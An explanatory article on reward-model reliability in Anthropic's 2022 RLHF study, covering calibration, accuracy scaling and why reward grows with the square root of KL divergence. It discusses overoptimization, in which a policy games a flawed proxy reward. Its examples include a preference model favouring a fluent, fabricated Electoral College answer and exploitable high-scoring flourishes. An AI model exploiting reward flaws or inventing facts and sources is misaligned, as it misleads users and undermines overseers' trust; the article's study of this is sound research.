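# Reward model robustness in Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless RLHF study

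## How the 2022 study turned human choices into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and pick one from each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and can then score any answer with a single number. The language model then trains to write answers that score higher. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used RLHF to turn language models of up to 52 billion parameters into chat assistants. They also measured how reliable the scores remained after a model had trained extensively to raise them.

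Anthropic wanted a model that answers questions well and declines to help plan a bank robbery. The score that training maximises stands in for that quality and is called the proxy reward, while the quality itself is the true reward. A mismatch between the reward in use and what its designers want is called reward misspecification. Training against a misspecified reward can go well for a long time, because at first answers that score higher are usually better. Past some point, further training may raise the score while the answers stay the same or get worse. Training past that point is called overoptimization.

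This was a practical worry in 2022, because RLHF was becoming the standard way to make an assistant. A language model's initial training teaches it to continue text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published a month before the Anthropic study, reported that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained without it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for finetuning the strongest language models, with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples. A weakness in the learned reward therefore affected how most leading assistants came to behave.

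The OpenAI team had used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Bai and colleagues trained theirs at seven sizes, which let them study whether larger reward models are also more trustworthy. They call their reward model a preference model, or PM.

### Collecting the choices

The comparisons came from conversations between crowdworkers and a model. At each turn, a worker typed a message, saw two possible answers, picked one, and continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers also rated how strongly they preferred the answer they picked. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally in training, whether the preference was slight or strong.

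The study gave workers two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for help with anything that text can do, such as answering a question or editing a letter, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as toxic language or criminal advice, and picked the *more harmful* answer. Training then treated the answer they did not pick as the better one. Bai and colleagues had red-teamers pick the more harmful answer so that they could fully explore how badly the models might behave, but this later complicated the models' handling of sensitive questions.

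The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic had already published definitions in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Under these, for instance, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs, and a harmless one politely refuses to aid a dangerous act. The researchers did give workers instructions in the 2022 study, including that lying isn't helpful, but they relied mostly on common sense and on the variety that comes from many conversations.

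At the start, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and held its "Masters" qualification, a status on the platform; others were freelancers from the site Upwork. The researchers selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers or with one another. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues, who screened their raters and wrote detailed instructions, report that those raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure agreement between researchers and raters. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 comparisons were unusually hard,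 though the choices behind the reward were still noisy.

The comparisons fall into three sets, according to which kind of model wrote the answers.

| Data set | Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial 52B assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same assistant, with a preference model choosing among its answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
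| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained models | 22,000 | none |

Askell and colleagues had found that a plain language model behaves quite well as an assistant if a long prompt of 14 example conversations comes before the user's message. They then trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt, a method they call context distillation. The initial assistant in the 2022 study was a language model with only this modification, and all the study's RLHF training started from it.

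In rejection sampling, the study's name for best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes several answers, most often 16, and a preference model trained on the base data selects the one it scores highest. Workers in this phase compared answers that the preference model had already selected. Anthropic collected the online set last, over about five weeks, using RLHF-trained models that it replaced roughly weekly. The base and rejection-sampling data together make up the "static" data set of about 140,000 comparisons, which most of the study's experiments use.

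Red-teaming nearly stopped after the first phase. Of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 used answers from the initial assistant, the least trained model in the project, so the preference models learned about harm almost entirely from its answers.

### From choices to a score

A preference model is a language model that reads a conversation and a final answer, then outputs one number instead of text. Bai and colleagues trained seven of them, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. They trained each model in three stages: ordinary training on text, then training on public data that contains some record of people's preferences (Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits), and finally a single pass over the crowdworkers' comparisons. Askell and colleagues had found that the middle stage lets a model learn more from a small number of human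 choices.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set it out step by step. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Give each answer a weight, exp(r), and let A's chance of winning be its share of the total weight:

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

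Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form in the Anthropic study:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, the prediction rises to 73%, with a gap of two points it is 88%, and with three it is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the real choice, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and about 2.13 if it was 12%.

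The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

To compare the preference model's predictions with people's choices, Bai and colleagues report the predictions as PM scores and the choices as Elo scores, which come from chess. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their answers at each turn, and the researchers fit Elo scores to the wins. A model that is D Elo points ahead should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the time, so a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, where one PM point equals about 174 Elo points. If the preference model's predictions are right, a policy that gains one PM point should gain that many Elo points with human raters.

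### From a score to a policy

In this last stage the language model is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for whatever decides what to do next. Here the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The prompts were conversations ending after the human's turn. Of these, 137,000 came from the static data, and a large language model wrote another 369,000 in imitation of good human ones.

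Training repeats a cycle in which the policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. PPO makes the words of an answer more probable if the answer scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. It also limits each adjustment by removing the incentive to move a word's probability more than about 20% from its value before the update. No human takes part in the cycle, which makes the method affordable but also means that nobody notices when a score is wrong.

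Bai and colleagues used the preference model's score directly as the reward, and they say they had no good reason to except that earlier work did the same. As a result, the pressure on the policy to score higher does not fade as its answers become hard to beat. Increasing its lead over a reference answer from three points to four raises the predicted win rate only from 95% to 98%, but adds as much reward as going from a tie to a one-point lead.

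One term in the reward pulls the other way:

total reward = PM score − 0.001 × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution over answers has moved from the initial policy's. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all possible answers, weighted by their new probabilities. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If there are only two possible answers and training moves their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

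Real answers consist of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the divergence adds up across them. If every token in a 128-token answer, the usual maximum in the study, shifted as much as in the example, the total divergence would be about 47 nats.

Such a penalty is meant to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues included one to reduce overoptimization. In the Anthropic study it probably had little effect, because the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. That kept the penalty below 0.1 PM points, the difference between a predicted win rate of 50% and one of 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

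The penalty term would provide little restraint even if training ran all the way to its optimum. At that point, according to a result that Chaudhari and colleagues use, the probability of each answer would be proportional to its initial probability times exp(score / penalty weight). With a weight of 0.001, if two answers started out equally likely and their scores differed by a hundredth of a point, the higher-scoring one would end up about 22,000 times as likely as the other, although people would be predicted to prefer it only 50.25% of the time. The actual runs stopped far short of that optimum. Presumably the small steps and the length of the run, rather than the penalty, kept the policies near their starting point, so the study is a fairly direct test of the preference model itself.

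### Three sources of misspecification

RLHF aims to raise what Chaudhari and colleagues call the "oracular" reward, the function that would perfectly express what people want. During training, people can check only the reward model's estimate of it. A rise in that estimate may be little evidence that the answers have improved if the reward model is inaccurate on the answers the policy now writes. A reward model is robust to the extent that its scores still match people's judgments on answers unlike those it trained on.

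The estimate can go wrong for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The 162,000 comparisons were too few to cover the possible answers. Anthropic's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows more than 10^600 different answers of 128 tokens, and although nearly all are gibberish, the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the comparisons. As Chaudhari and colleagues point out, many scoring functions fit the same comparisons equally well but disagree elsewhere. Training makes this worse by moving the policy towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. The preference model then ends up scoring text that differs from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. More comparisons help, especially comparisons of the new kind of text.

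Crowdworkers in the study often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though checking a link takes seconds. Other errors are much harder to catch. Bai and colleagues show an answer about the origin of the word "gaol" whose mistakes most readers would miss without a reference book. A preference model that learns such choices perfectly will reward plausible errors, and training it on more choices by the same people will make it learn their mistaken preferences more exactly. Researchers and workers agreed 63% of the time, and some of their disagreements must be honest differences of taste rather than mistakes. Casper and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot represent people who want different things.

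If the task is poorly defined, the reward can differ from what the designers wanted even when raters follow the instructions and the preference model learns their choices. The study's example is red-teaming. Workers who pick the more harmful of two answers show the model what to avoid, but they seldom lead the conversation to a really good reply to a harmful request. Better raters or a larger network would not have fixed this. Bai and colleagues proposed having workers pick the best answer instead.

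Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF similarly, into faults in the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Policy faults fall outside reward misspecification. A policy can behave badly in new situations even if every reward it received in training was correct, and no improvement to the preference model would prevent that.

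## How well the preference models predicted choices they had not seen

The simplest way to test a preference model, without any reinforcement learning, is to measure its accuracy on comparisons kept out of its training. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people picked, so guessing would give 50%. On helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest preference models were about 72% accurate.

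An accuracy of 72% is hard to judge on its own because people's choices are noisy. If people would split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, even a perfect forecaster would be wrong 30% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models' predicted probabilities matched how often people made those choices.

### Calibration

A preference model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among all the pairs for which it predicts a 73% preference, people should pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Doubling all of a well-calibrated model's scores would not change its accuracy, since the same answer would still score higher in each pair, but one-point gaps would become two-point gaps, and predictions of 73% would become predictions of 88%. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either.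 A model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer people prefer.

Calibration also matters for training a policy, because the conversion from PM points to Elo points holds only if the scores are well calibrated.

To get enough test data, Bai and colleagues trained separate preference models on 65% of the static data and kept the other 35% for testing, roughly 50,000 comparisons, instead of the usual 5%. They grouped the test pairs by the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. They then plotted accuracy against that difference, alongside the curve that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a perfectly calibrated model.

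Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gap in scores predicted. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores could be trusted as probabilities, at least for answers like those in the training data and for scores within the range they tested.

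In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. They grouped each model's predictions into bins and computed its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. More accurate models tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was imperfect, so accuracy and calibration are worth measuring separately. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, possibly because a small slip there makes the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

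### Accuracy among high-scoring answers

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards answers with high scores, so the preference models' accuracy at that end of the scale matters most. To test it, Bai and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that all the models had the same average on a common set of answers. They then measured accuracy on only the test pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

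Anthropic's researchers offer three explanations for why the models had more trouble when both answers scored high. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability. The training data contain very few good answers of that quality, so a model has little to learn from at the top of the scale. And two high-scoring answers will usually have similar scores, which makes it harder to predict which one people preferred.

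Similar scores would lower accuracy even if nothing were wrong with the preference model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfectly calibrated model is right 73% of the time when the two scores differ by one point, but 56% of the time when they differ by a quarter of a point. Removing pairs with wide gaps therefore lowers its average accuracy. In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and answers are paired at random. The average gap is then 1.33 points, and averaging the formula over all pairs gives an accuracy of 75%. If both answers must score above 2, the average gap halves and accuracy falls to 65%. If both must score above 3, accuracy falls to 58%.

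Meta's paper on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), supports this explanation with human ratings. Annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the held-out pairs rated "significantly better". Accuracy was 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another less on the similar pairs. Because people judged how close the answers were, the pattern doesn't depend on the reward model's own scores. It also shows that accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest ratings, the kind that Meta's model could barely predict.

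None of this rules out the other two explanations. One could separate them by comparing, only for pairs above a threshold, the model's accuracy with the average probability it gave to the higher-scoring answers. If the two match, close scores explain the whole fall in accuracy. If accuracy is lower, the model is overconfident about good answers. Neither of the study's two plots shows this comparison.

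That gap in the evidence matters because Bai and colleagues later cite the calibration plot for their claim that preference models become less calibrated at higher scores. The plot's horizontal axis is the *difference* between two scores, so a pair scoring 4.0 and 3.9 has the same horizontal position as a pair scoring 0.1 and 0. The plot therefore can't show whether calibration changes with the level of the scores, and it could even hide such a change. Suppose that predictions of 73% come true 65% of the time for high-scoring pairs and 81% of the time for an equal number of low-scoring ones. The average is 73%, so the point sits exactly on the ideal curve. Thies and colleagues describe the same effect with forecasts of rain. The threshold plot does use the level of the scores, but it shows falling accuracy, which a perfectly calibrated model would also produce. The claim may still be true,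 but the evidence for it has to come from experiments with trained policies.

Bai and colleagues tested their final preference model, trained on all the data, on held-out comparisons from each collection phase. Its accuracy was 74% on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. The answers had improved with each phase, at least by the preference model's own scores, and the researchers took the drop in accuracy as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

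If the gaps between scores were about a third smaller, that alone would account for the whole decline, with no loss of calibration. By the formula, a calibrated model is right 74% of the time if every gap is 1.05 points, and 67% of the time if every gap is 0.71. The data sets differ in other ways too. The online set is by far the smallest, and it lacks the red-teaming comparisons that make up nearly half of the base set. The 67% also does not measure how well a preference model scores answers from an unfamiliar policy, since this one had already trained on other comparisons from the online set.

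### What larger models and more data bought

Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the preference model, and D is the number of comparisons it was trained on. The study doesn't state the base of the logarithm. The figures below assume the natural logarithm, because the study elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is correct only for that base.

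| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 percentage points |
| Ten times the comparisons | 3.5 percentage points |
| From the smallest model (13 million parameters) to the largest (52 billion) | 5.8 percentage points |

If the logarithm were base 10, each gain would be less than half as large. Either way, accuracy improves slowly. Going from 72% to 80% with more data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or about 17 million, if the trend continued that far. It can't continue indefinitely, because at some point the remaining errors will be on pairs that people disagree about.

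This limit may not have been far away. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, although Meta had collected over a million comparisons of its own. Meta's data came from different annotators judging different models, so this is weak evidence about what more of Anthropic's own data would have achieved.

The fit is also specific to one kind of data. On a public set of comparisons between summaries, Bai and colleagues found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula captured this change. They suspected it was connected to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries.

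Larger preference models were less sensitive to an unbalanced mix of training data. When the researchers gave red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

More recent results suggest that size alone still improves accuracy only a little. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, reports 69.97% pairwise accuracy for the best conventional reward model, which outputs a single score and has 8 billion parameters. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to act as the judge, reached 69.77%, only about three points above a judge with 7 billion. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, however, found that size and the choice of starting model mattered most.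 It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Anthropic's preference models had roughly that kind of start, from intermediate training on public preference data.

### Confident mistakes about honesty

All these tests use crowdworkers' choices as the standard, and crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time. For a more independent standard, Bai and colleagues used about 200 comparisons written by Askell and colleagues, around fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. The preference model scored the intended answer higher in 86% of them. People averaged 75% on the same test, according to the team behind Google's Pathways language model.

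The preference models also gave clearly lower scores to the harmful replies in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public collection in which people had labelled a chatbot's replies as harmful or not. They did so even though these conversations probably differed a good deal from the training data.

However, the 52-billion-parameter model was very confidently wrong on three of the 200 comparisons. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and subtly false or misleading.

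In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the preference model strongly preferred a false answer to a better one in which the assistant apologized for not knowing and suggested a Google search. In the false answer, the assistant claimed to have found the facts on a government website and explained the Electoral College in several fluent sentences. It gave each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, leaving out the two for its senators. It put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. It then blamed gridlock in American politics on this near-unanimity requirement, which doesn't exist.

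A researcher wrote the false answer, but the preference models had been trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the model did so badly, and they treat the case as a plausible failure of robustness. But crowdworkers seldom checked facts and might have chosen the false answer too. If they would have, the model predicted their choice correctly, and the fault lies in the human choices. Showing the pair to crowdworkers would have helped to settle this.

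The test item is questionable because whether an answer is honest depends on what the AI knows. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and call ignoring it a major weakness of their honesty items. "I don't know" is an honest reply only if the model can't explain the Electoral College. The other answer is bad either way, because it invents both its facts and its source. A policy trained against this preference model would have an incentive to do the same.

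### What held-out tests leave out

In 2021, Askell and colleagues expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the quality of the preference model. Meta's researchers similarly wrote in *Llama 2* that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. If that were so, a developer would need to know little beyond the preference model's held-out accuracy.

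In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well a policy trained on it performs. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, each with a different share of the human choices deliberately reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy and how much true reward a policy gained by training on it, compared with a policy trained directly on the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. With PPO, the most informative tests paired an answer that was among the best available with a middling one. Anthropic's preference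 models were least accurate at this high end of the scale.

Accuracy predicts even less when the test and the training differ in kind. *RewardBench 2* reports that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different range of prompts. Anthropic avoided both problems, since its preference models and policies came from one family of language models and many of the prompts for both came from the same conversations. Even so, accuracy did not carry over between helpfulness and harmlessness in its study, where preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

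The policy also changes during training. In a held-out test, each kind of answer appears as often as the original models wrote it. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a flourish that scores far higher than it should. Only about 0.2% of test comparisons will include such an answer, so the flaw will barely affect measured accuracy. Best-of-n sampling will find one for 1.6% of prompts when n is 16, and for 63% when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further and train the policy to use the flourish regularly. Bai and colleagues' calibration result describes answers that their models wrote before this optimization began.

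## Why reward rose with the square root of divergence

During reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues plotted the average preference model score of the policy's answers against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. In all their RLHF runs, the points lay close to a straight line for much of training, so a policy needed about four times the divergence to double its gain in score.

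"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" called the linear relation between reward and the square root of divergence striking, and proposed several uses for it, such as predicting the result of a large training run from a small one. The paper explained the relation by arguing that training changes the policy only slightly. Later work showed that the same linear relation can appear no matter how much the policy changes, which weakens some of the proposed uses.

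### What the plots show

The plots come from two sets of runs, with policies in the same seven sizes as the preference models. In one set, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model, and the lines were roughly parallel, so policies with different starting scores gained reward at about the same rate per unit of √KL. In the other set, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size, and the lines were less regular.

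Smaller policies were harder to keep stable, and the researchers cut some runs short. They thought the instability probably arose because 52-billion-parameter models had generated the preference models' training data, so much smaller models gave answers unlike those the preference models had learned to score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran similar experiments at OpenAI with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The scores their policies trained on also seemed eventually to grow roughly in proportion to √KL. But a straight line fitted their best-of-n results poorly, and they found no satisfactory formula for these scores under either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, so the relation is only a decent approximation.

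### The small-change explanation

This section expands the explanation that Bai and colleagues sketched in a few sentences. Let p(y) be the initial policy's probability of giving answer y, and suppose training multiplies it by 1 + t·h(y). The function h describes which answers become more or less likely, and t is the size of the change. Because the probabilities must still add to 1, the average of h under the initial policy is zero.

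The KL divergence is the sum over all answers of p(y)·(1 + t·h(y))·ln(1 + t·h(y)). For small x, (1 + x)·ln(1 + x) is approximately x + x²/2. The x terms average to zero, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ t² × variance of h

The average score changes by

gain = t × covariance of h and the score

So the divergence grows with the square of t, while the gain grows with t itself. Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ ρ σ √(2 KL)

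where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the initial policy, and ρ is the correlation between h and the score.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, and one scores a point more than the other. Raising the probability of the better answer to 55% adds 0.05 points to the average score and increases the divergence from the starting model to 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60% instead adds 0.10 points and increases the divergence to 0.020 nats, which is twice the gain and four times the divergence.

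The divergence is zero at the starting point and can never be negative, so it is at a minimum there and has no term proportional to t. The score usually does have such a term, because nobody had optimized the initial policy for PM score and there was no reason for it to be at a peak, where small changes make almost no difference.

The formula may also explain why the lines were parallel. The slope depends on the spread of the initial scores, σ, and on how well training targets the score, ρ, but not on the average initial score. If large and small policies began with a similar spread and PPO targeted the score about equally well in both, their slopes would be about the same. Scoring a sample of answers from each initial policy would test whether the spreads were similar.

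### Whether the change was small

The approximation is safe only if most answers keep roughly their original probability, which requires a KL divergence well below 1 nat. The study's runs typically stayed below 100 nats, a very loose limit. The exponential of the divergence is the typical factor (strictly, the geometric mean) by which the trained policy's answers have become more probable. This factor is about 22,000 at 10 nats and about 5 × 10^21 at 50 nats.

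The argument partly holds if divergence is counted per token. Spread over 128 tokens, 10 nats is 0.08 nats per token, about the divergence produced by moving from 50/50 to 70/30 between two answers. If each token contributed separately to the score, the gains would add up across tokens just as the divergence does, and the square-root relation would hold as long as the change in each token stayed small. It might even hold for slightly larger changes, since the quadratic formula gives 0.32 nats for a move from 50/50 to 90/10, fairly close to the true figure of 0.37.

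However, a preference model scores an answer as a whole, and a single "not" can reverse the answer's meaning. The study's robustness experiments also capped answers at 32 tokens, so the same total divergence meant four times as much change per token as in a 128-token answer. It is plausible that the change was small early in training, but doubtful that it was still small towards the end.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of training stays in the small-change region. That inference works only if nothing else produces a straight line.

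### A ceiling that holds for changes of any size

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, found an explanation that puts no limit on how far the policy moves. It requires only that extreme scores be rare under the initial policy, roughly as rare as under a normal distribution. Statisticians call such scores sub-Gaussian. The exact condition is that, for every number t, the average of exp(t × (score − mean score)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Then for any policy, whatever method produced it,

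gain ≤ σ √(2 KL)

For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation. For other sub-Gaussian distributions it may have to be somewhat larger.

The proof is short if the initial scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use it on the way to a law that also includes the amount of preference data, and they trace the square root to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. It starts from a general inequality, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also lists among its tools. For any function F of the answer,

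average of F under the new policy ≤ KL + ln(average of exp(F) under the initial policy)

Under the new policy, the average of F − ln(new probability / initial probability) is the average of F minus the KL divergence. The average of any quantity is at most the logarithm of the average of its exponential, so this difference is at most the logarithm of the average, under the new policy, of exp(F) × initial probability / new probability. That average equals the average of exp(F) under the initial policy.

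Now let F be t × (score − μ), for some positive t. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(F) is exactly exp(t²σ²/2), so

t × gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(2 KL)/2, so the tightest bound is σ√(2 KL).

A divergence of 2 nats therefore allows reward to rise by at most 2σ, and 8 nats by at most 4σ. If scores are normally distributed, only about one in 32,000 of the initial policy's answers scores more than 4σ above the average. At 100 nats the limit is about 14σ, too far out for any feasible amount of sampling to confirm that scores are still normally distributed.

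Some policies reach the ceiling exactly. If training shifts the normal distribution of scores upwards by m without changing its shape, the divergence is m²/(2σ²), so m = σ√(2 KL). The ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(score / penalty weight), produces this kind of shift. As the penalty weight falls, its reward plotted against √KL follows a straight line however far the policy moves, so a straight line does not imply a small change.

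### Checking the ceiling with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling offers a convenient check, because one can calculate its divergence without training anything. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's answers that score lower. The ranks of randomly drawn answers are spread evenly over this range. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average works out at −1/n, so

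KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares the resulting ceiling with the average gain when scores are normally distributed.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

Between n = 2 and n = 1,000, best-of-n gets more than 90% of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence. The ratio of its gain to √KL rises by only about 4% over that range, so a plot of gain against √KL would look straight. Yet best-of-1,000 is a drastic change that makes the very best answers almost 1,000 times as likely.

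Bai and colleagues pointed out that an earlier OpenAI study of summarization contained a similar pattern for rejection sampling, and suggested that reinforcement learning might change a policy in much the same way. They used ln 64, or about 4.2 nats, as the divergence of best-of-64 sampling, but the fuller formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 3.2.

Even the fuller formula can overstate the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model can give only two answers, each with a 50% probability, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far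 below 1. That is reasonable to assume for a paragraph of free text, but not when the model nearly always gives the same short answer.

### Why PPO stays on a line below the ceiling

Mroueh's bound explains why scores can't rise faster than √KL. It doesn't explain why PPO's scores, which stay below the bound, should still rise linearly with √KL. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, such as switching from "do not" to "don't" when the preference model scores them equally.

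The divergence is exactly the sum of two parts, one from the change in how scores are distributed and one from changes among answers with the same score. Only the first part counts towards the ceiling. If that part is always a quarter of the total, and training moves the scores as efficiently as possible, the gain plotted against the square root of divergence is a straight line with half the maximum slope. On this account, the plots in the Anthropic study show straight lines because a roughly constant share of PPO's divergence did not contribute to the gain. None of the derivations explains why that share would stay constant.

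Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so √KL grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a policy moved at random, divergence itself would grow only in proportion to the steps, so theirs seems to have kept moving in much the same direction. Anthropic's policies plausibly did the same, because the study's KL penalty was so weak. If so, the linear relationship between reward and √KL means that reward rose by about the same amount with every step.

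### What became of the proposed uses

One of Bai and colleagues' "bolder guesses" was that the line is an upper bound on reward for a given divergence. Mroueh's theorem confirms that the bound has a square-root form if the scores are sub-Gaussian. But the bound is σ√(2 KL), and the line measured in a particular PPO run can lie well below it. Another method may do better at the same divergence, as best-of-n did in the OpenAI experiments. No method can exceed the bound unless the initial policy's scores have tails heavier than sub-Gaussian.

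Fatter tails make the best possible gain much larger. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, for example, very high values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same σ. A KL divergence of 2 nats then allows a gain of up to 3.5σ instead of 2σ, and 8 nats allows up to 10.4σ instead of 4σ. At high divergence, the best possible gain becomes nearly proportional to KL rather than to its square root.

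Predicting large runs from small ones is the most practical of the proposals. If the lines are parallel, one can measure the slope by training a small policy, then use it to predict how much a large policy will gain over its starting score. For example, if a small policy gains 2 points by the time it reaches 16 nats, a large policy that starts at a score of 1 should reach about 3 at the same divergence. This method doesn't predict how far the large run can go before it becomes unstable or leaves the line. It also relies on slopes measured from small policies, whose training was the least stable.

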